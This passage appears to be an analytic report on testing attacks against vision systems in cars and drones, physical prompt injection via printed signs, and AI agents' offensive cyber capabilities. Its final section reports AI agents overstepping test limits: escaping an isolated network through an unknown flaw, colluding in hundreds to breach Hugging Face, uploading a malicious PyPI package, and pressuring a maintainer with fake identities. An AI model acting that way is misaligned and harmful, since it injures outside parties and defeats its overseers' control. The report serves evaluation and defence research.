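Each attack came in two versions, designed against different substitute models. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both, which makes five pairings of car and sign. Testing six patterns for each pairing gave 30 combinations. The team drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs on every run.

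| Attack | Cross-model success rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The laboratory results overstated the threat from FTE and understated the threat from RP2. FTE had the best record against research models, and the paper that introduced it also reported success on one unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars in this test. RP2 had the worst record, yet one version of it hid the stop sign from C2 on every run, as did one version of SIB. A manufacturer that relied on the published rates would have treated FTE as the greatest threat and RP2 as the least.

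The 6.67% is also an average over very different products. Two of the six patterns hid the stop sign from C2, and that rate is more relevant to a C2 owner than the average. None of the other 24 combinations worked, including those with speed-limit signs on the same car.

With only three runs per combination, three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%, so a single failed combination is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. The attacks failed in all 54 runs on the other three cars, which would be unlikely if their success rate there were above about 5%. Wang and colleagues explain that testing took over two hours per car. Thirty runs per combination would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed.

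Their estimate of the market share these results represent is less convincing. They say the results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure includes the sales of all five candidate brands, although the team tested only four. It also assumes that each brand uses the same system in all its models. If the untested brand was Toyota, the largest of the five, the share drops to about 19%.

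The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% reflects different measures of success as well as the difference between products and research models. The original papers mostly counted the video frames in which an attack worked. Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, so an attack could work in most frames and still count as a failure.

### One clear sight of the sign

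Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars stored signs in memory. To check, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 responded every time as if the sign were still there. Software that only tracks an object from frame to frame typically keeps it for three seconds at most, but these cars kept a sign until they had passed its position, however long that took.

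With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, because one clear sight is enough to store it. An attacker who wants to fake a sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose there are *m* such moments and the attack works at moment *j* with probability *f<sub>j</sub>*. If the moments are independent, then

$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

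With ten moments, an attack that works 90% of the time at each one hides the sign with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. An attack that works only 10% of the time at each moment fakes a sign with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. The second formula also gives a red team's chance of at least one success in repeated tries.

Researchers usually measure success over stretches of road, such as 5 to 10 metres from the sign, and not at single moments. Wang and colleagues adapted the formulas to such data. If the car can detect the sign from distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and needs a clear view for time *t* to store it, the approach contains *d*/(*vt*) moments. When the approach is divided into *n* equal stretches with measured success rates *f<sub>1</sub>* to *f<sub>n</sub>*, each stretch contains *d*/(*nvt*) of them. The two system-level measures are then

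$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

SysHA applies to hiding attacks and SysAA to "appearing" attacks, which fake a sign. An attack with a respectable average success rate can still score poorly on these metrics. Against the research model it was designed to fool, RP2 hid a stop sign in nearly all frames beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of those between 5 and 10 metres. It averaged 56.8% over the whole approach, but its SysHA was 6.6%.

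The formulas can also reverse a comparison. SIB has a hiding version and a faking version. Counted by frames, hiding worked about three times as often as faking against the model the attacker had designed for. At system level, faking succeeded more often, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. Against other models, the rates were 64.2% for faking and 12.4% for hiding. However, the team calculated these values from outdoor recordings and research models, and tried only hiding attacks on the four commercial cars. Nobody has confirmed on those cars that faking a sign is as easy as the formula predicts.

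The results depend heavily on *t*, which is unknown. The memory experiment shows only that one second is enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged their results over values from 0.05 seconds to one second. A car that approaches at 30 mph and can detect a sign from 30 metres would have about 2 moments to detect it if *t* is one second, and about 45 if *t* is 0.05 seconds. An attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would hide the sign 79% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second.

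Speed has a similar effect. A car at 5 mph has six times as many chances to detect the sign as a car at 30 mph. If one second is needed to store a sign, the same 90% attack would succeed 24% of the time at the slower speed and 79% at the faster one. So if the formula is right, the rooftop test made hiding harder than it would be on a road, and 6.67% could be too low for ordinary driving. The speed difference also weakens one argument for the memory explanation. Wang and colleagues note that their formula gives an average of about 13% against research models, not far from the 6.67% on real cars, but they calculated the 13% for speeds of 25 to 35 mph. At 5 mph the formula would give a much lower figure.

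The moments also aren't independent, because consecutive views of a sign look much alike. If each attack either worked at all ten moments or failed at all ten, the 90% attack would hide the sign 90% of the time, and the 10% attack would fake one only 10% of the time. The true figures probably lie between these values and those from the formula.

The results from the four cars are the strongest reason for caution about the memory explanation. C1 resisted all six patterns though it showed no sign of a memory, and C2, the only car that an attack fooled, had one. Memory may well have protected C3 and C4, but something else must have protected C1. Wang and colleagues can't tell what it was because the software is closed, and they call memory only a potential major factor.

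### When a wrong label changes what the car does

An attack succeeds at model level if the model's output is wrong, and at system level if the complete product then does the wrong thing. Several tests have found attacks that succeeded only at model level. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the full driving system, which also included tracking, planning and control. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians carried patterns meant to make the model detect a stop sign. Several patterns often did so without making the vehicle stop.

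The rest of the system does not always make a car safer. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) studied 72 disturbances, such as rain, blur and missing sensor data. These were not attacks, but they let the team compare the same faults at different levels. The researchers first applied the disturbances to recordings, then checked which ones the car's computers could generate fast enough. They ran those on live sensor data while a Volkswagen Passat drove itself along a public street at 20 km/h.

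Errors on the recordings only moderately predicted failures on the street. For the camera-based system, the rank correlation was 0.56, where 1 means the disturbances ranked in the same order on both measures and 0 means no relation. None of the five camera settings with the largest errors on the recordings was among the five with the highest failure rates on the street. Simulated raindrops caused large errors on the recordings, yet the car finished the route even at the highest severity. A glass-like blur caused errors less than a third as large on average, but made the car oversteer.

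The same car also had a system based on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. For that system, the correlation between missed objects and failures was only 0.40. During some runs, the software stopped detecting parked cars for a few frames. Lambertenghi and colleagues think even such brief gaps may be enough to cause a collision. If so, the rule for stored signs doesn't hold for obstacles. An attacker may have to hide a stop sign the whole way to make a car miss it, but could cause a crash by hiding a parked van for a fraction of a second.

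Tests on recordings can still help engineers fix models, even though they rank dangers poorly. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the camera-based model on disturbed images and drove it in real conditions, with a wet road, mud on the windscreen, sun glare and raindrops. The retrained model completed all 12 runs and the original completed one. Both models had learned to drive on the street used for the test, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

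### Drones, written signs and surveillance cameras

Attacks on drones show a similar gap between a researcher's own equipment and commercial products. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacked drones that follow a person and hold their distance by keeping the person the same size in the picture. A pattern on an umbrella made the tracking model lock on to a small part of it, so the drone moved closer as if the person were walking away.

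The team first tried this on a drone it had built, using tracking models that it knew in full. From each of the seven starting distances, the best patterns brought the drone to within half a metre, but the team carried it by hand for safety instead of flying it. The team then made ten flights with each of three commercial drones, and only one of its patterns worked. That pattern drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres in 60% of flights and to within 6 metres in 30%, but never made it crash. It crashed a DJI Neo in 60% of flights and a HoverAir X1 in 80%. With ten flights, an observed rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

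As with RP2 on C2, this pattern was more effective than the laboratory tests had suggested. In those tests, it never brought the team's own drone close enough to crash. Part of the difference may come from the starting distance, since the two drones that crashed follow people at about 2 metres, while the team's drone started at 6 to 12 metres. Xie and colleagues also suspect that the two lighter drones lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro makes on its tracking.

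Newer driving systems may use models that read text as well as images, which makes a physical form of prompt injection possible. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes an attack developed at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that uses only a sign with a misleading instruction. In simulation, such signs made a drone choose a crowded roof over an empty one in 68.1% of cases. The rate rose to 92% when the drone's decisions fed back into a running simulation. The attack worked 81.8% of the time against DriveLM, a driving model.

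Ismail (2026) notes in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that the tests used simulations and a miniature car, so they don't necessarily point to a danger for vehicles now on the road. The tests do show how sensitive such attacks are to appearance. In one case, DriveLM ignored a sign until the researchers changed its colours.

Researchers can also use small vehicles to test whether an attacker can keep control over time. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers steered a physical test vehicle by showing it a sequence of patterns on a phone screen. The vehicle was programmed to go straight, but it followed the whole sequence of left, straight and right in both test environments. This is stronger evidence than a single misread photograph, because each turn changed what the camera captured next. The result comes from the researchers' platform and does not show whether the attack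 would work on a car on sale.

Machine vision can also fail at tasks other than reading signs. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black and white stripes can make camera-based systems misjudge the distance to an obstacle. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) reports that Flock's number-plate cameras, which are already in use, could not identify a specially wrapped Toyota as a car. That was a single demonstration, so it gives no failure rate for other cars or lighting conditions.

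### What a closed track leaves out

A controlled site makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. Wang and colleagues put up their signs on a car-park roof, where they weren't on any map, so the results reflect what the cars' cameras detected. On a public road, a car might still get the speed limit from map data. Ismail points out that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign may also detect the crossing traffic and brake.

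Light and distance also limit the results. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes reflective patches designed to cause misreadings at night, which a test on sunny afternoons would probably miss. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) tested an infrared display in front of real signs at 5 to 20 metres. The display misled most of the tested models about a 30 km/h sign, but it works only when the attacker switches it on, so an inspection at any other time would find a sign that cameras read correctly.

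Defences also need to be tested at realistic distances. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that hardened models read an altered speed-limit sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases, against 6 of 16 for ordinary models. The 16 cases came from four photographs, each shown to four models, and the farthest photograph was taken from 4.6 metres. A car at 30 mph covers that distance in about a third of a second. The attack was designed against other models, so the test doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who had studied it.

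Tests of cars on closed tracks usually leave out the ordinary driver, while military exercises can test a vision system together with the people who use it. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a symbol failed to appear on the car's display, but an attentive driver would still see a stop sign with stickers on it and stop. Drivers are less able to help when the car is steering. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites work in which patterns on the road surface made an automated lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react.

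Like red-teaming, these tests don't show how often attacks occur in use. Wang and colleagues also didn't give the attacker a chance to adapt. They tried each pattern on the cars as it had been designed for research models. A real attacker could buy or rent the same model of car as the victim's and keep changing the pattern until one worked, much as Morgulis and colleagues did with their television screen. The 28 failed combinations are therefore weak evidence that the cars would resist such an attacker.

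## Cyber ranges and live networks: measuring what AI agents can attack

Besides testing how AI systems withstand red teams and altered road signs, evaluators test how well AI agents can attack other systems. They give an agent a computer, network access and a goal, and record how far it gets.

Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI puts a model in its highest cyber category, Critical, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. Both criteria involve hardened targets, so success on a weakly protected network can't show that a model is Critical, though failure there would suggest that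 it isn't.

### From single puzzles to real networks

Evaluators can choose among four degrees of realism, and each still leaves something out.

| Test | What the agent faces | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | One self-contained puzzle | The rest of the network, and anyone watching |
| Cyber range | A simulated network that takes many linked steps to cross | Security staff and real users |
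| Defended range | The same, with people or software that detect and respond | Real users and real business |
| Authorised live test | A working network, with its owner's permission | Whatever the safety rules forbid |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models for the British government, started with puzzles and then built its own ranges. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly. But a range can take months to build and gives results on only one network, while a puzzle suite covers dozens of separate problems.

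### Puzzles that no longer separate the models

In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also converts puzzle results into a "time horizon". It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about a sixfold increase per year.

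The suite has only six puzzles rated at eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every run, so AISI can no longer tell how long a task would have to be before such a model started to fail.

A perfect benchmark score can also be a poor guide to how well a model exploits new flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the same model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have been easier, or the model's training data may have included descriptions of them.

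### Novices with chatbots, then agents

RAND has tested people and AI agents on the same puzzles. In its first study, novices and more technical users, some with a security background, had up to eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder puzzles. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the puzzles, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

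This is strong evidence that these puzzles no longer require expertise. It's less direct evidence about novices, because the researchers ran the agents themselves. Both the models and the way people used them changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

One agent also used progress that a different model had left on the same target, which saved it time and money. At least one recorded time may therefore be too short. Sperisen and colleagues warn that only partly repairing a system after a break-in may make the next attack quicker and cheaper.

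### A network attack in 32 steps

Real attacks link many such tasks together, so AISI built a range called The Last Ones. It simulates a company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second range, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is not evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

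A small improvement in an agent's success rate at each step can greatly increase how often it completes a long chain. The agent must succeed at every step, so if the steps are independent and it succeeds at each with probability *s*, it completes all *n* steps with probability *s*<sup>*n*</sup>. To complete a 32-step chain 30% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 96.3% at each step. To complete the chain 60% of the time, it needs about 98.4%, which is only about two percentage points higher.

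In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It also finished the industrial range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first completions of that range. With only ten attempts per version, the rise on The Last Ones would be weak evidence of improvement on its own, so the industrial range completions matter more.

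### Zero Energy, December 2026

The April result is now out of date. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest range so far. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

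Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research parts. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the machines run security software. The agent had to gain administrator control of the research part. Unlike in the earlier ranges, the builders had not planted a route for it to find.

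| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is above about 78%. But all twelve runs were on one network, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do on others.

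The models also had an unplanned advantage: Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that a configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems than intended, though no passwords. In effect, they started as intruders with a foothold, so the result is good evidence of what they can do after a break-in but weak evidence of whether they can break in. AISI plans to test models both with and without a foothold in the next version. It ran all the tests with the internet off, which keeps agents from reaching real systems by mistake, as some have in other tests.

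The network also differed from a real company's in ways that made it easier to attack in some respects and harder in others. One Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But the network had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that real companies accumulate. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh doesn't think the result proves that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

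AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate per request doesn't measure how far a persistent attacker would get in an operation that takes hours and many requests.

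### What a defender would change

Nobody defended The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview paid no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no response to incidents, whether by people or by AI. That omission could inflate the scores a great deal. Suppose defenders have a probability *d* of detecting and stopping the attack at each step. The chance of completing the attack becomes

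$$P = \big(s(1-d)\big)^n$$

An agent that fails only when defenders stop it would complete a 32-step attack 72% of the time if *d*, the chance of being stopped at each step, is 1%, and 19% of the time if *d* is 5%. These figures assume that *d* is the same at every step and doesn't depend on what happened at earlier steps. But a team that misses the first alarm may miss the rest, and an agent that had to avoid alarms might work more quietly and slowly.

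GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A team that examines alerts within the hour would have had time to interrupt it, but one that reads them the next morning would not. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Haigh said that such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time.

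Separate tests suggest that models have improved less at evading detection than at other skills. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra in simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. The gap between the two models on Zero Energy was as large as possible, but it might be much smaller on a range that required evasion.

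Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy's builders had overlooked an open route.

Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluators now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, partly because evaluators are running out of harder passive tests to give models. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which attack-only tests don't measure. They accept that tests with active defenders are more complex and expensive, and that the outcome depends on the defenders' skill. A single score for an agent would then make little sense unless evaluators also reported which team the agent had beaten.

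Facilities for such tests exist. The Irish Times' *'There is real pressure'* (2026) describes NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise, in which some 1,800 people from 34 countries spent seven days defending digital versions of their own countries' systems against a NATO red team. One of the two Irish teams lost control of its virtual energy grid for 10 to 15 minutes before recovering it. Ordinary ranges have no defenders, so they can't measure recovery time. The exercise offers a model for testing AI agents, but it produced no results about them because AI was peripheral to it. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, but its hardest range in December still had no security team.

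### Small budgets

Some test conditions lower scores, such as limits on how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model may process. When AISI estimates time horizons, it allows 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest puzzles on every attempt under that limit, and also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed.

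The effect is larger on ranges. In April, Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. Under the puzzle suite's limit, it would have stopped after about 3% of that, and AISI would almost certainly have recorded a failure. The institute therefore treats its results as a minimum, since better tools, more money or human guidance could improve them.

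### Ten professionals and a university network

A test on a live network shows the effect of better tools most clearly. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., December 2025) compared agents with ten professionals on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. In a penetration test, testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours to work, starting with an ordinary student's access.

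Lin and colleagues also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model directs several others and a separate step checks findings before submission. They tested one version that ran on GPT-5 and another that combined several models. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. The researchers scored each finding for technical difficulty and severity.

| Place | Participant | Submitted | Valid | Score |
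|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

Three other agents found nothing. Two refused the task and one stalled early on.

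The better version of ARTEMIS came second, and its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would also have come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings. But the result comes from a single run, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for statistical tests.

Three of the agents in the table used GPT-5, yet their scores ranged from 19.4 to 53.2. On a set of puzzles, GPT-5 had solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. The puzzle scores therefore did not predict the large difference between the two on the live network. Testing a model with weak tooling can seriously underestimate its abilities, even when the tooling makes little difference on puzzles.

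The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals. Only 2 of the professionals' 71 submissions were invalid, compared with 7 of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. In one case, ARTEMIS reported successful logins when the server had sent it back to the login page. Such errors are a bigger problem for a defender than for an attacker, because security staff must investigate each report, while an attacker soon finds out that a login doesn't work.

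ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that let them control a Windows machine through a web page. ARTEMIS reported minor faults in the same product and moved on, and it found the serious flaw only when the researchers later gave it hints. But working through text commands helped both versions of ARTEMIS break into an old server whose web page modern browsers refused to load. None of the professionals broke into that server. Models have since become much better at using graphical interfaces, so agents built in late 2026 may not have this weakness.

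Lin and colleagues put the cost of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the version that came seventh, while the version that came second cost $59 an hour.

The test's safety rules removed much of the network's defence. The university had intrusion detection and other controls on its more sensitive systems, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The results therefore probably overstate how far an agent would get unnoticed. A researcher also watched each agent and could stop it at any time.

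Other rules probably made the results understate what an attacker could do. The rules prohibited phishing (tricking people into giving access) and anything that might interrupt services or destroy data. Phishing is one of four routes that together began 88% of incidents at large organisations, according to the NCSC findings in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Ten hours is also short, since most professional tests last one to two weeks.

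Owners who test their own systems can get useful results without knowing how a real attack would go. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to search a staging copy of their research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which British officials used AI to scan public government code. It cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily translate into finding and fixing real flaws.

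### What defenders saw in autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using automated frameworks originally designed for red-teaming. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited existing weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no new abilities. The weaknesses included default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*).

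This is compatible with Zero Energy, where AISI watched models devise new techniques. A range measures how often attempted attacks succeed on a network with the easy openings closed, while the NCSC's report is mainly about how many attacks are attempted. Attackers have no reason to run a 15-hour operation when a leaked password would get them in.

Attackers also tend to use weaker models than AISI does. The NCSC mentioned cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, and illegal resellers of access to commercial models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's estimate that open models reach the level of the best closed ones after four to seven months. Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to the Astra models' to appear during 2027. If that is right, OpenAI's safeguards will do little to keep such abilities from attackers,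 because users can remove an open model's safeguards.

The evidence from real attacks is also incomplete. "A marked rise" doesn't give the size of the increase, and the NCSC's latest annual figures end in August 2026, just before the increase began. They record 1,831 reports of attacks, of which 337 needed the agency's support. The security company Infrawatch counted 8,105 machines running automated attack frameworks, but legitimate testers use the same software, so this isn't a count of attackers.

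The role of AI may be unclear even in a prominent case. In late November an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and the prime minister said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the government has not publicly identified the tools or methods. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the attackers needed skill close to what AISI measured on Zero Energy or just exploited a basic security weakness.

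## Cyber tests that reached real systems by mistake

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organisations during cyber tests. Because the targets were real, these events provide evidence that a cyber range can't, although nobody planned them as field trials. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI ran the models without the usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents reached the internet in different ways.

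| Test by or for | Route to the internet | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misconfiguration | Four incidents in seven runs |
| Meta | Misconfiguration | One company breached |
| Google | Misconfiguration | Three companies breached |
| AISI | Deliberate access | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| OpenAI | Agents broke the isolation | Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own network breached |

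### An open connection, a granted one and a broken barrier

Anthropic's incidents all occurred in capture-the-flag tasks built by Irregular, the company that later tested GPT-6 Astra. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents discovered. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of customer data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it in under an hour, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company's systems and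 stopped after recognising that the company was real.

In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut itself off from its target and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times. It also broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information.

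The Meta and Google cases are known mainly from statements to journalists. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its model had exploited a flaw in an outside service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the company's internal systems. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May using guessed or publicly exposed passwords. A Google vice president said the model stopped in all three cases (TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*). Google hasn't said which Gemini model was involved, so outsiders can't check how reliably that model stops.

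AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test network while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. The agents had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in software on the network and used it to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,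 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence so far that the abilities measured in cyber ranges transfer to working networks. The agents found unknown flaws in live systems without seeing the source code, and Hugging Face, unlike AISI's ranges, had a security team, which detected the attack and stopped it. But ranges usually test one agent at a time, and Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones, however long it ran. Anthropic's models mostly relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, so their incidents are better evidence of what the models were willing to do than of what they could do.

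### What the counts can show

AISI's 10 runs out of 122 are about 8%, but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 runs, about nine each. That is only mildly reassuring, because nine runs without overstepping are compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%.

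The runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

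Anthropic's count is hard to turn into a rate because it is unclear how many runs to divide by. The July review found six cases among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500, but Anthropic doesn't say in how many of those runs it did. The seventh case was in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and found no further cases as serious. Dividing seven by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because most of those runs probably had neither an open connection nor anyone to attack.

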